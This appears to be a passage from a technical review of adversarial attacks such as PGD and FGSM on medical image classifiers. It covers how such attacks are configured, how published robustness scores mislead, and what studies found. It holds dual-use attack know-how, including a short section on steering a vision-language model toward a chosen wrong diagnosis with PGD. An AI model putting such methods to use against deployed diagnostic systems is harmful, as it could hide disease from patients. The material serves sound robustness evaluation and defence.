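Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the ball of allowed perturbations, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped between endpoints, so they were separate local maxima. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

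Step 3 is a conjecture, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They concede that isolated maxima with much higher losses may exist and argue only that first-order methods would struggle to find them. In support, they report that their networks also resisted other attacks. One of these replaced the cross-entropy loss with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is based on the gap between logits. It left 46.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, close to the 45.8 percent under ordinary PGD, but it also searched with PGD and so did not test a different search method.

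The 100,000 restarts produced no outliers, so outliers must be rare for this attack on these ten images. If one start in 33,000 led to an outlier, 100,000 starts would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But every run used the same loss and the same kind of step, so a different search might still find outliers.

Croce and Hein later tested something close to step 3. Their version of PGD adjusts the step size automatically and adds momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. They compared it with fixed-step versions on 43 networks trained or modified to resist L-infinity attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, the most successful fixed-step version left an average of 54.84 percent of images correctly classified, and the automatic version left 54.00 percent. This small difference fits the conjecture fairly well, but only for averages under one loss. When Croce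 and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy loss with one of their own, the average fell to 48.53 percent. Changing the loss lowered accuracy much more than changing the search method did, and the 100,000 restarts had all used the same loss.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that cross-entropy is only a stand-in for the error that the attacker wants, and that the change that maximises it need not cause an error. In a network with three classes, for example, one allowed change might give the true class a probability of 0.34 and the other two 0.33 each, for a loss of 1.08 and a correct prediction. Another might give the true class 0.45 and the other two 0.50 and 0.05, for a loss of only 0.80 but a wrong prediction. An attack that returns the change with the highest loss would miss this adversarial example, even if its search were perfect. The same flaw can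 affect a network that sorts nine tissue types. It cannot affect the pneumothorax network, which has only two classes, because its prediction is wrong whenever the loss exceeds 0.69.

The argument also did not cover attacks that use no gradients. Mądry and colleagues expected their networks to hold up better against attackers without gradient access, but Croce and Hein found an exception in their MNIST network. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores, left 88.56 percent of images correctly classified, compared with 90.57 percent for the automatic PGD. On the CIFAR-10 network, the automatic PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 44.75 percent correctly classified compared with 53.10 percent for Square Attack. Croce and Hein state in a companion paper, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2020), that no attack other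 than an exact method can be the best for every network and dataset.

PGD's largest failure as a robustness test appeared under the L2 norm. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to test their MNIST network, which was trained only on L-infinity attacks, and reported that it also resisted sizeable L2 changes. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network with the same design and method and tested it with an L2 budget of 2. It classified 78.1 percent of images correctly under PGD, but 14.0 percent under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels.

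The cause was the network's first layer, which had learned filters that ignore any pixel darker than about 0.3. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are black, with a value of 0, and an L-infinity attack with ε = 0.3 can't raise them past that threshold, so the filters are a real defence against such attacks. An L2 attack can concentrate its budget on a few pixels and push them well above 0.3. But at a pixel value of 0, the gradient through these filters is also 0, so it gives PGD no information about which pixels to change. This is gradient masking, and the network learned it from adversarial training with PGD itself. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also found that MNIST networks with threshold filters tended to be vulnerable to L1 and L2 attacks that use no gradients.

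The argument supports a narrower claim than "universal". When a network has been adversarially trained and the attack stays within the norm used in training, PGD usually gets close to the results of other gradient searches that use the same loss. Many tests of medical models fall outside those limits, because the models were not adversarially trained or use some other defence.

### One network, many scores

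The 2017 results of Mądry and colleagues show how much a score depends on the attack. Each half of the table covers one network with fixed weights and a fixed budget.

| Data and budget | Attack | Backward passes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
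| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On MNIST, the drop in accuracy from 95.6 to 89.3 percent means that errors more than doubled, from 4.4 to 10.7 per 100 images. Adding steps or restarts lowered accuracy, and adding both lowered it the most. When Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the two networks that Mądry and colleagues had released, accuracy fell a little further, to 88.50 percent on MNIST and 44.04 percent on CIFAR-10.

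The attacker's access changed the score even more. The CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0 percent of images correctly under seven steps of PGD computed on its own weights. When Mądry and colleagues computed the same attack on a separately trained copy and tested the network on the resulting images, accuracy was 64.2 percent. With a copy that had received only ordinary training, it was 86.0 percent, almost the same as with no attack. A paper could truthfully report any of these three numbers as this network's accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255.

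A robustness score should be reported with the attack's settings, and several scores are more informative than one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of each of its main ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images with no attack, under 100 steps of PGD, and under AutoAttack.

### Adversarial training since 2017

PGD training is still the basis of the most robust image classifiers, although the loss function and training data have changed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the current recipe for CIFAR-10. The inner attack is nearly the same as the original, with ten PGD steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. A newer loss, TRADES, balances accuracy on unaltered images against accuracy on attacked ones. The largest change is in the training data, which now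 includes up to 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

The extra images address robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines during training even though the training loss keeps falling. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a network trained without synthetic images reached 55.27 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. A slightly smaller network reached 63.35 percent with 1 million synthetic images and 67.31 percent with 20 million, though it also trained for longer. Their own addition, training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the diffusion model, raised their best CIFAR-10 result from 71.31 to 72.03 percent, so data and computing power account for most of the progress.

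The best network in that study loses much more accuracy when the budget is larger. It classifies 95.13 percent of unaltered images correctly, 91.74 percent under AutoAttack at 2/255, and 72.03 percent at 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the best result was 56.42 percent at 4/255.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 network listed on *RobustBench* at 8/255 scores 93.6 percent on unaltered images and 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04 percent for the 2017 network. AutoAttack can still find adversarial examples for about one in five of the images that the network normally classifies correctly.

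Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which robustness papers seldom mention. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained networks from *RobustBench* with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained networks were on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The average gap was 7.59 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.47 points for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Bunzel took the figures for ordinary networks from published results instead of training matched pairs, so some of the gap may come from other differences in training. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 entries average 93.65 percent accuracy on unaltered images, so the loss on that dataset is smaller than it once was.

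Researchers have also applied adversarial training to medical images, where a loss of accuracy on unaltered images would affect ordinary patients even if no one attacked the network. If the pneumothorax network lost as much accuracy as the ImageNet networks did on average, it would misread 18 or 19 of every 100 unaltered X-rays instead of 10.

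## How the attacks are set up for medical data

Researchers designed FGSM and PGD for everyday photographs, which usually have 8-bit colour values and one label each. A CT scan may have 4,096 possible values per pixel, a chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, and an electrocardiogram (ECG) is not an image. Researchers who attack such data have to choose a budget, a number of steps and a definition of error, and each choice can change the score.

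Many published tests leave these choices unexplained. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) noted in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* that many earlier medical studies did not tune the budget and that some did not report all their settings. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that 14 used potentially strong attacks such as PGD, but with very few steps and small budgets.

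### What each setting does to the score

Worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay level as the perturbation budget ε grows, so scores at different budgets are not comparable. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* used a PGD budget of 10 for chest X-rays, 4 for optical coherence tomography scans and 1 for skin images, presumably in grey levels, so its scores can't show which kind of image is easiest to attack.

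Averaging scores over budgets can also hide differences in how networks respond to small and large changes. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* reports each network's mean score over budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. A network that scored 85, 65, 25 and 5 percent at those budgets would have a mean of 45 percent, and so would one that scored 55, 50, 40 and 35 percent. The first would be much more robust to changes of one grey level and much less robust to changes of eight.

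At large budgets, some of the damage may come from general corruption of the image rather than from the adversarial pattern. Bortsova and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling each adversarial change across the image, which kept its size but destroyed its pattern. For retinal photographs, shuffled FGSM changes lowered the AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.85 at ε = 0.02, but to 0.73 at ε = 0.06, so part of the damage at the larger budget came from corrupting the images.

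The choice of norm matters more as images get bigger. Spread evenly, the L2 budget of 0.5 in *RobustBench* allows a change of about 2.3 grey levels per colour value in a small photograph, but only 0.57 per pixel across the pneumothorax network's 50,176 pixels. Copying an L2 budget from small photographs to X-rays therefore makes the test about four times milder per pixel, and the score will probably rise.

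Some attacks do not require the tester to choose ε in advance. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) distinguishes attacks that maximize the loss within a fixed distance, as PGD does, from attacks that find the smallest change that causes an error. The second kind gives a distance for each image, and a tester can use these distances to calculate robust accuracy at any ε.

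If the tester keeps the worst result for each image, restarts can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. If one random start in ten leads to an error on a particular X-ray, a single run has a 10 percent chance of finding it and 20 independent runs have an 88 percent chance. More steps usually lower the score too, but in a transfer attack they can weaken the attack by fitting the change too closely to the substitute model. When Bortsova and colleagues attacked retinal networks through substitutes at ε = 0.02, the AUROC was 0.44 under FGSM and 0.56 under PGD.

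When a network has three or more classes, the choice of loss affects the robustness score, because maximizing cross-entropy can move PGD away from inputs the network would misclassify.

The label used to compute the loss also affects the measured accuracy. If the tester supplies none, CleverHans uses the network's own prediction. This avoids label leaking and is sensible for images that the network reads correctly, but on misread images the attack can push the network toward the correct answer. Suppose the pneumothorax network reads 90 of 100 X-rays correctly, and an attack based on its own predictions reverses all 100 answers. The 10 wrong answers become correct, so the measured accuracy is 10 percent, even though the network reads no X-ray correctly both before and after the attack. The tester can avoid this by counting the original 10 as errors whatever the attack does to them.

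In CleverHans' *attacks module*, the lowest and highest pixel values for clipping are optional settings. If a tester omits them, the attack can make pixels darker than black, which lowers the score with images that no file could contain. Setting the wrong range can be worse, because the clipping may make the network fail by itself. If software has rescaled an image so that black is −2 and white is 2, clipping it to between 0 and 1 turns the darker half of the scale into a single grey.

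### The step-budget check

PGD can move a pixel no further than the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Comparing this product with ε takes a few seconds and exposes some weak tests:

- If the attack starts from the original image, the product must be at least ε for a pixel to reach the edge of the ball.
- If the attack starts from a random point, the product should be at least 2ε, because a pixel may start at one edge and need to reach the other.

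The PGD attack in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* takes 10 steps of ε/4, for a total of 2.5ε, so it passes both checks at every budget. Bortsova and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01, for a total of 0.2, which is ten times their main budget of 0.02 and more than three times their largest budget of 0.06.

A test with ε = 8/255 and 10 steps of 0.5/255 would not cover the full range that ε allows. If the attack started from the original image, no pixel could move by more than 5/255, so the result would only describe a budget of 5/255 or less. Raising ε to 16/255 would leave the score unchanged, which a reader might mistake for robustness.

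Narrowly failing the second check is less serious. The seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training took steps of 2 grey levels at ε = 8, so it could move a pixel by at most 14 levels, or 1.75ε. Only pixels that start within 2 levels of one edge of the allowed range cannot reach the other edge, and even they can get within 2 levels of it.

An attack that passes the check can still be weak, because pixels may move back and forth. Ghamizi and colleagues ran 25 steps of PGD on chest X-ray networks and found that accuracy on the most probable label rose from 3.84 to 8.06 percent as they increased ε. They suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger ball.

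The step size can also be too large. If it is at least 2ε, every step with a non-zero gradient moves the pixel to one edge of its allowed range, so PGD never tests the values in between.

### Published budgets on one scale

The same ε can allow pixel changes of different sizes in different studies because networks use different input ranges. An L-infinity budget in 8-bit grey levels equals ε divided by the distance between black and white in the network's units, multiplied by 255. A budget of 0.02 is 5.1 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 1 and 2.55 on a scale from −1 to 1.

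Bortsova and colleagues report rescaling images to the range from −1 to 1, so their perturbation limit of 0.02 equals 2.55 grey levels. Finlayson and colleagues also used 0.02, with 20 iterations, but do not give the input range in their paper. In their released code, *adversarial medicine*, the script for a different attack, *craft_attack_patch.py*, converts a pixel value v to v/127.5 − 1 and clips images to the range from −1 to 1. Both this script and the PGD script load a model file with the same name, so the PGD limit was probably 2.55 grey levels too.

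In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) attacked networks that identify types of kidney and stomach cancer from microscope slides. Their three main budgets, 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015, are far smaller. The paper's main text gives no input range, and the table uses an assumed range of 0 to 1.

| Study | Published ε | Input range | Grey levels out of 255 | PGD steps |
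|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | 0.02 | Probably −1 to 1 | 2.55 | 20; the printed formula uses ε as the step size |
| Bortsova and colleagues | 0.02 | −1 to 1 | 2.55 | 20 steps of 0.01 |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | 0.00025 to 0.0015 | Assumed 0 to 1 | 0.06 to 0.38 | Not in the main text |
| *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* | 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 | Assumed 0 to 1 | 1, 2, 4 and 8 | 10 steps of ε/4 |

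On these assumptions, the largest budget in the table is about 125 times the smallest.

### Saving the attacked image

An 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so if an attack moves a pixel from 120 to 120.38, saving the image returns the pixel to 120. All three of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' main budgets are below half a grey level, so rounding would restore the original image. Their input range is uncertain, but this hardly affects the conclusion, because a change of 0.0015 would reach half a grey level only if black and white were less than 0.77 apart, and the usual ranges are wider.

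An attacker who has to submit an 8-bit file could instead change pixels by one whole grey level. This is a budget of 1/255, or 0.0039, which is still tiny but about 2.6 times the largest of those three budgets. A network that fails at 0.0015 may well fail at 1/255, but the tester has to check, because the attacker can now change pixels only by whole grey levels.

The attacker may also be able to exploit resizing. Suppose a hospital stores an X-ray at 896 by 896 pixels, and software averages each 4-by-4 block to produce the network's 224-by-224 input. Raising 6 of the 16 pixels in a block by one grey level raises the average by 0.375, almost exactly the change that rounding would otherwise have erased. This works only if the software keeps the fractional part of the average.

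A tester can pass unrounded numbers directly to the network without saving a file, and the result is a valid measure of how sensitive the network is to small changes. But to show that someone could carry out the attack with an ordinary image file, the tester has to save the attacked image, reopen it and run the network again.

Rounding also matters at larger budgets. At a budget of 2.55 grey levels, FGSM would move a pixel from 120 to 122.55, and ordinary rounding would save it as 123, which is outside the budget. Rounding towards the original value gives 122, a change of two grey levels, which is the largest that an 8-bit file allows within this budget. Lossy compression such as JPEG changes the pixels again, so the tester should measure the change after compression.

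Files with more bits preserve smaller changes. A budget of 0.0015 is about 6 levels in a 12-bit image and 98 levels in a 16-bit image, if the image uses the full range. Many scanners produce 12-bit values that software stores in 16-bit files. If the tester divides these values by 65,535, the largest 16-bit number, the whole image lies between 0 and about 0.06. A budget of 8/255 then lets each pixel change by about half the scanner's range, which would make almost any network look fragile.

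### Hounsfield units and display windows

CT values are measured in Hounsfield units (HU), on a scale that sets water at 0 and air at −1,000. Before an image reaches a radiologist or a network, software usually selects an interval of this scale, the display window, and maps it to shades from black to white. Values below the window become black, and values above it become white. For a network with inputs from 0 to 1, the allowed change in HU is ε times the width of the window.

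| Window width | One 8-bit grey level | Change allowed at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 HU | 1.6 HU | About 12.5 HU |
| 4,000 HU | 15.7 HU | About 125 HU |

A tenfold difference in the attack budget could change the correct answer. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that detects faint cylinders, with contrast levels of 45 and 55 HU, in scans of a plastic test object. With a budget of 125 HU, an attacker could darken a 45 HU cylinder until it matched its surroundings, making "no object" the right answer. With a budget of 12.5 HU, the attacker could darken the cylinder and brighten its surroundings by 12.5 HU each, which would still leave 20 HU of contrast.

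Balli and colleagues give ε for the normalised image and do not convert it to HU, so readers cannot compare their budgets with those contrasts. A budget in HU would let a radiologist judge whether a perturbation of that size could hide a real lesion.

Windowing also removes information that matters to an attacker. Suppose the window runs from −160 to 240 HU. A lung pixel at −800 HU then appears black in the network's input. If the tester attacks the windowed image at ε = 8/255, nominally about 12.5 HU, PGD can brighten that pixel to the equivalent of about −147.5 HU. An attacker editing the original scan would have to raise the pixel by more than 650 HU to get the same result. A test on the windowed image therefore allows much larger changes to these pixels than the nominal 12.5 HU.

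### Attacking before or after preprocessing

Windowing is one of several steps between the stored file and the network. Bortsova and colleagues reduced chest X-rays to 256 by 256 pixels and cropped retinal photographs to the visible field. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues standardised the stain colours of their slides. If the attack starts after such steps, the threat model assumes an attacker who can alter data inside the software. Bortsova and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker's image goes directly into the network.

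To test a model against an attacker who can only edit the stored file, the tester treats preprocessing as the first part of the network and computes the gradient back to the stored pixels. The budget then applies to the file. Some preprocessing steps block the gradient, such as rounding, which has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The tester has to approximate rounding in the backward pass, or the attack will stall and the robustness score will be too high.

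Resizing can help or hinder the attacker. If the software averages blocks of pixels, the attacker can copy each change in the small image to every pixel in the matching block of the large one, so no pixel needs a larger change than in the small image. If the software keeps only one pixel from each 4-by-4 block, the attacker needs to alter only one pixel in 16.

Normalisation changes the units of ε. Many networks subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 in the image becomes 32/255 in the normalised data. A tester who applies ε = 8/255 after normalisation therefore lets each pixel change by only two grey levels, and the network will look more robust than it would with the intended eight.

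### Choosing what to attack

The deployed threshold matters even for a network that gives one of two answers, as in most of the worked examples so far. If a screening programme refers every patient with a pneumothorax score above 0.1, an attack that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.4 changes the most probable answer but not the referral. The tester should count errors at the clinic's threshold, and count missed disease separately from false alarms.

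A chest X-ray network may instead give a separate score for each of 14 or 18 findings. An attack on the total loss can succeed by changing findings that are not of interest, and the loss can rise without the reported score getting worse. Ghamizi and colleagues found that accuracy on the top label rose with ε, while accuracy on the top three labels fell from 34.56 percent at 0.5/255 to 13 percent at 4/255. They suggest that the attack may have used too few steps to lower top-label accuracy. It may also have raised the total loss over all the labels without displacing the top one.

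The top-three measure is the share of the three most probable true labels that are also among the network's three most probable labels. If the true labels are pneumothorax, effusion and atelectasis, and the network's top three are effusion, pneumothorax and nodule, the score is two out of three.

Ghamizi and colleagues also propose an attack that aims for unlikely combinations of diseases. They count how often each pair of labels occurs together in a large X-ray collection and give rare pairs a high weight. For each image, PGD then pushes the network towards labels that rarely accompany its original top label. This change of objective lowered top-label accuracy from 13.78 to 2.69 percent for one network. But a rare combination is not necessarily a dangerous error. Attacking the pneumothorax score alone is a simpler way to test whether an attack can hide a pneumothorax.

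In segmentation, the network labels every pixel, for example as tumour or background. The usual attack maximises the average loss over all pixels, which can give a small tumour very little weight. If the tumour covers 100 of 50,176 pixels, a network that misses it completely can still label 99.8 percent of the pixels correctly. The tester can restrict the loss to the tumour and report the Dice score, which is zero when the network misses the tumour completely. The score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas.

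A network that performs two tasks may need a separate attack for each. The network that Balli and colleagues tested gives a confidence score and marks the location of the cylinder. They ran one attack on the confidence loss alone and another on the coordinate loss alone. They judged the success of the second attack by the distance between the predicted position and the one a human observer had marked, allowing for the cylinder's size. The two attacks had quite different success rates, which a single combined loss would have hidden.

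Pathology slides are too large for most networks to process whole, so Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues selected 100 random tiles of 512 by 512 pixels from each slide and averaged the tile predictions. An error on one tile may not affect the patient's result. If the model gave every tile a cancer probability of 0.8, an attacker would have to reduce that probability to zero on 38 tiles to bring the average below 0.5. They calculated AUROC per patient but attack success rate per tile. They define success as a change in the prediction score, but since some of their rates are as low as 2 percent, they presumably counted changes in the predicted class.

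Other slide networks learn how much weight to give each tile. An attack on such a network should use the loss for the whole slide, because altering a few influential tiles may be enough to change the slide's prediction, and the attack may also be able to change the tile weights.

A 3D scan of 128 by 128 by 128 gives the attacker about 2.1 million values to change, 42 times as many as the pneumothorax X-ray. Software often splits such a volume into overlapping blocks. If the tester attacks each block separately, a point where blocks overlap may end up with two different values, which is impossible in a single scan. The attack has to keep one change for the whole volume and, at each point, add up the gradients from every block that contains it.

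An ECG records voltage over time, so the natural unit for ε is the millivolt. A ten-second, 12-lead recording at 500 samples per second has 60,000 values. If the software divides the signal by a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts, an ε of 0.05 in the network's units equals 0.01 millivolts, or a tenth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper. FGSM may move neighbouring samples in opposite directions, which makes the trace jagged in a way that a cardiologist could notice and a filter could remove. A realistic test would limit the attack to smooth changes and include the device's filters.

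Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. They generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an answer with tokens t_1 to t_K and a question q, the loss is

L = −Σ_k log p(t_k | x + δ, q, t_1, …, t_{k−1})

When a model answers in text, the tester can choose a wrong answer, such as "No pneumothorax", and run PGD to lower the loss on that answer. Raising the loss on the correct sentence is a poor objective, because the model may simply reword "There is a pneumothorax" as "A pneumothorax is present", which is still correct. Someone then has to check what the generated text means. If the model picks its words partly at random, the tester should also repeat the question on the unaltered image, since the answer may change without an attack.

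### Can people see the change?

Researchers often choose ε so that people cannot see the change, but they have judged visibility in different ways. Finlayson and colleagues describe their PGD changes as imperceptible based on their own inspection. Bortsova and colleagues viewed original and attacked images side by side. With ε at 2.55 grey levels, the change was visible but subtle in chest X-rays and almost imperceptible in retinal photographs and pathology images. They chose this ε because it was the largest at which the change still looked subtle in all three image types.

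They also calculated the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The supplement by Bortsova and colleagues gives these averages for FGSM at the same budget:

| Image type | SSIM | What the researchers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photograph | 0.92 | Almost imperceptible |
| Chest X-ray | 0.95 | Visible but subtle |
| Pathology | 0.99 | Almost imperceptible |

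The retinal photographs changed the most as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), but Bortsova and colleagues found the change easiest to see in the X-rays. A single SSIM threshold for all medical images would therefore not have matched what they saw. They note that no accepted threshold exists and recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues came closer to such a study, but used only three pathology tiles and one doctor. They attacked the tiles with PGD at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5, and the doctor, who did not know the strengths, judged whether each image contained noise. Using logistic regression, they estimated a detection threshold of 0.19 for changes computed on a convolutional network and 0.13 for those computed on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches.

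If the inputs ran from 0 to 1, these thresholds would be 48 and 33 grey levels, more than ten times the 2.55 levels at which Bortsova and colleagues found changes in pathology images almost imperceptible. The doctor may have found noise harder to spot without the original image alongside. Another possible explanation is that the number and size of the steps stayed fixed, so the actual change to the image stopped growing at some point while the nominal ε kept rising. The thresholds come from one observer and three tiles, so they are a poor guide for other laboratories.

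In the CT study, Balli and colleagues call changes at ε = 0.01 imperceptible and report severe distortion at about 0.2 and above. They do not describe a blinded test of either judgement.

Visibility also depends on the attack, even at the same L-infinity budget ε. FGSM changes almost every pixel by the full ε, while PGD can leave many pixels with smaller changes. At ε = 0.06 on retinal photographs, Bortsova and colleagues measured an average SSIM of 0.58 for FGSM and 0.82 for PGD on one type of network.

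In a clinic where a radiologist reads every image, a visible change may raise suspicion. Where only software reads the images, a person may never see the change, so a test limited to invisible changes would understate what an attacker could do.

### Settings that every report should state

The example column describes a possible PGD test of the pneumothorax network.

| Setting | What to report | Example |
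|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Weights, queries or a substitute model, with its training data and design | Full access to the weights |
| Point of attack | Stored file or processed data, and the steps in between | 224-by-224 image after resizing |
| Input range | Values of black and white where the budget applies | 0 to 1 |
| Norm and ε | Network units and grey levels, HU or millivolts | L-infinity, 2/255, two grey levels |
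| Steps | Number, size and their product as a multiple of ε | 20 steps of 0.5/255, or 5ε |
| Starting points | Random or original, and the number of runs | 10 random starts, worst result kept |
| Loss and label | Formula, and whether the label is true, predicted or a chosen target | Cross-entropy, true label |
| Clipping | Lowest and highest allowed values | 0 and 1 |
| Rounding | Bit depth, compression and whether the tester reopened a saved file | No file saved, values not rounded |
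| Definition of error | Threshold, findings and unit counted | Wrong class at 0.5, per X-ray |
| Scores | Result without an attack and at each ε | 90% clean, 45% robust at 2/255 |
| Visibility | Observers, number of images and viewing conditions | Two radiologists, 50 image pairs, blinded |

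## What the attacks have shown about medical models

An attacker with full access to the weights can use PGD to fool most medical image classifiers that were not trained to resist it, often with changes of a few grey levels or less. Researchers agree less about whether medical images are unusually easy to attack, whether some kinds of network resist attacks better than others, and how much a defence reduces accuracy on ordinary scans.

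### Undefended classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on leading medical systems of the time. Each was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, first trained on ImageNet photographs and then on medical images.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Clean AUROC | Accuracy under white-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer | 91.0% | 0.910 | 0% |
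| Pneumothorax | 94.9% | 0.937 | 0% |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 0.858 | 0% |

AUROC also fell to 0 in all three tasks, so the networks scored the diseased images below the healthy ones. Their average confidence in these wrong answers was 100 percent, compared with 90 to 96 percent on unaltered images. A clinic that sent only uncertain cases to a doctor would have missed the attacked images.

A separate experiment with visible patches suggests that the computed pattern causes the errors, rather than any resemblance to disease. When Finlayson and colleagues pasted in part of a real image that the network confidently assigned to the wrong class, accuracy was still between 67.5 and 92.1 percent. A patch computed from the network's gradients lowered it to below 1 percent.

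Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked the same three kinds of image with smaller perturbation limits. At 1/255, PGD left none of the retinal photographs or chest X-rays and only 0.43 percent of the skin images correctly classified. FGSM left 29.98 percent of the skin images correctly classified, so a test with FGSM alone would have made that network look partly robust. Even at 0.3/255, PGD left only 0.56 percent of the X-rays correctly classified, although saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase a change that small.

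Their X-ray network was probably a poor detector even before the attacks. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.99 percent, but its AUROC was only 0.61, compared with 0.937 for Finlayson and colleagues' network. When healthy patients far outnumber sick ones, a network can get such scores by labeling nearly everyone "no finding." If that happened here, most of the successful attacks caused false alarms rather than missed cases of pneumothorax.

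Ma and colleagues also trained X-ray networks to recognise three or four classes. Under FGSM at 0.3/255, accuracy was 16.26 percent with two classes, 10.07 percent with three and 3.01 percent with four. Clean accuracy also fell as they added classes, but only from 93.99 to 84.26 percent, which is too little to explain the drop under attack. With more classes, there are more wrong answers that an attack can produce.

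Accuracy under attack can be misleading without the clean accuracy beside it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites accuracies under attack of 25.6 percent for CT, 23.9 percent for mammography and 6.4 percent for MRI at ε = 0.004. The networks had classified 75.4, 76.4 and 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly. In each case the clean and attacked accuracies add up to about 100 percent, as they would if the attack had reversed every answer, right or wrong. The CT network probably scored four times as high as the MRI network under attack only because it had made more mistakes beforehand, not because it was more robust.

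### Are medical images easier to attack?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs. Their strong attacks usually succeeded at budgets below 1/255, whereas they put the budget needed for photographs at more than 8/255, a figure taken from earlier work by Kurakin and colleagues on targeted attacks. Forcing an ImageNet network to choose one particular class out of 1,000 is harder than forcing a two-class network to make any mistake, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. A fair test would use the same attack, network design and number of classes for both kinds of image.

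They offer two explanations for the vulnerability. Medical images often have complex textures, so large areas of the image can influence the output. More importantly, in their view, networks designed for ImageNet are too large for simple medical tasks. They changed images step by step in two directions and found that the loss rose much more sharply around medical images than around photographs. This is consistent with the second explanation, but they did not test smaller networks. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026) reviews other proposed causes, including highly standardised images, similar backgrounds and a shortage of labelled data.

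### Are the attacks easier to detect?

Ma and colleagues also reported that attacks on medical images are easy to detect. They trained a separate classifier on the values in the second-last layer of each network to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. Its AUROC was above 0.98 for all four attacks on all three kinds of image. A detector trained only on FGSM examples or only on PGD examples also recognised the other attacks perfectly. Ma and colleagues note that on photographs, detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks.

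The attacks appear to draw the network's attention away from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image. Medical images usually activate only a small region of the network's internal map, so this disturbance stands out.

A detector based on distances between neighbouring images did less well, scoring 0.65 for FGSM on skin images. The skin test set contained only 107 images before the attack. The attacks were also not designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knows about a detector can search for a change that fools both the detector and the diagnostic network, and Ma and colleagues suggest that attacks focused on diseased regions might be harder to detect.

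### Convolutional networks and transformers

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. They trained both to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients and tested them on slides from 249 patients at another centre. The table gives each network's AUROC under PGD, with and without adversarial training.

| PGD budget | ResNet | ResNet, adversarially trained | Transformer | Transformer, adversarially trained |
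|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.922 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.906 |

Without adversarial training, the transformer resisted the attack far better than the ResNet. On the harder task of distinguishing two types of stomach cancer, the ResNet's AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.000 at the largest of these budgets, and the transformer was again significantly more robust. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues therefore recommend transformers for large-scale use in pathology.

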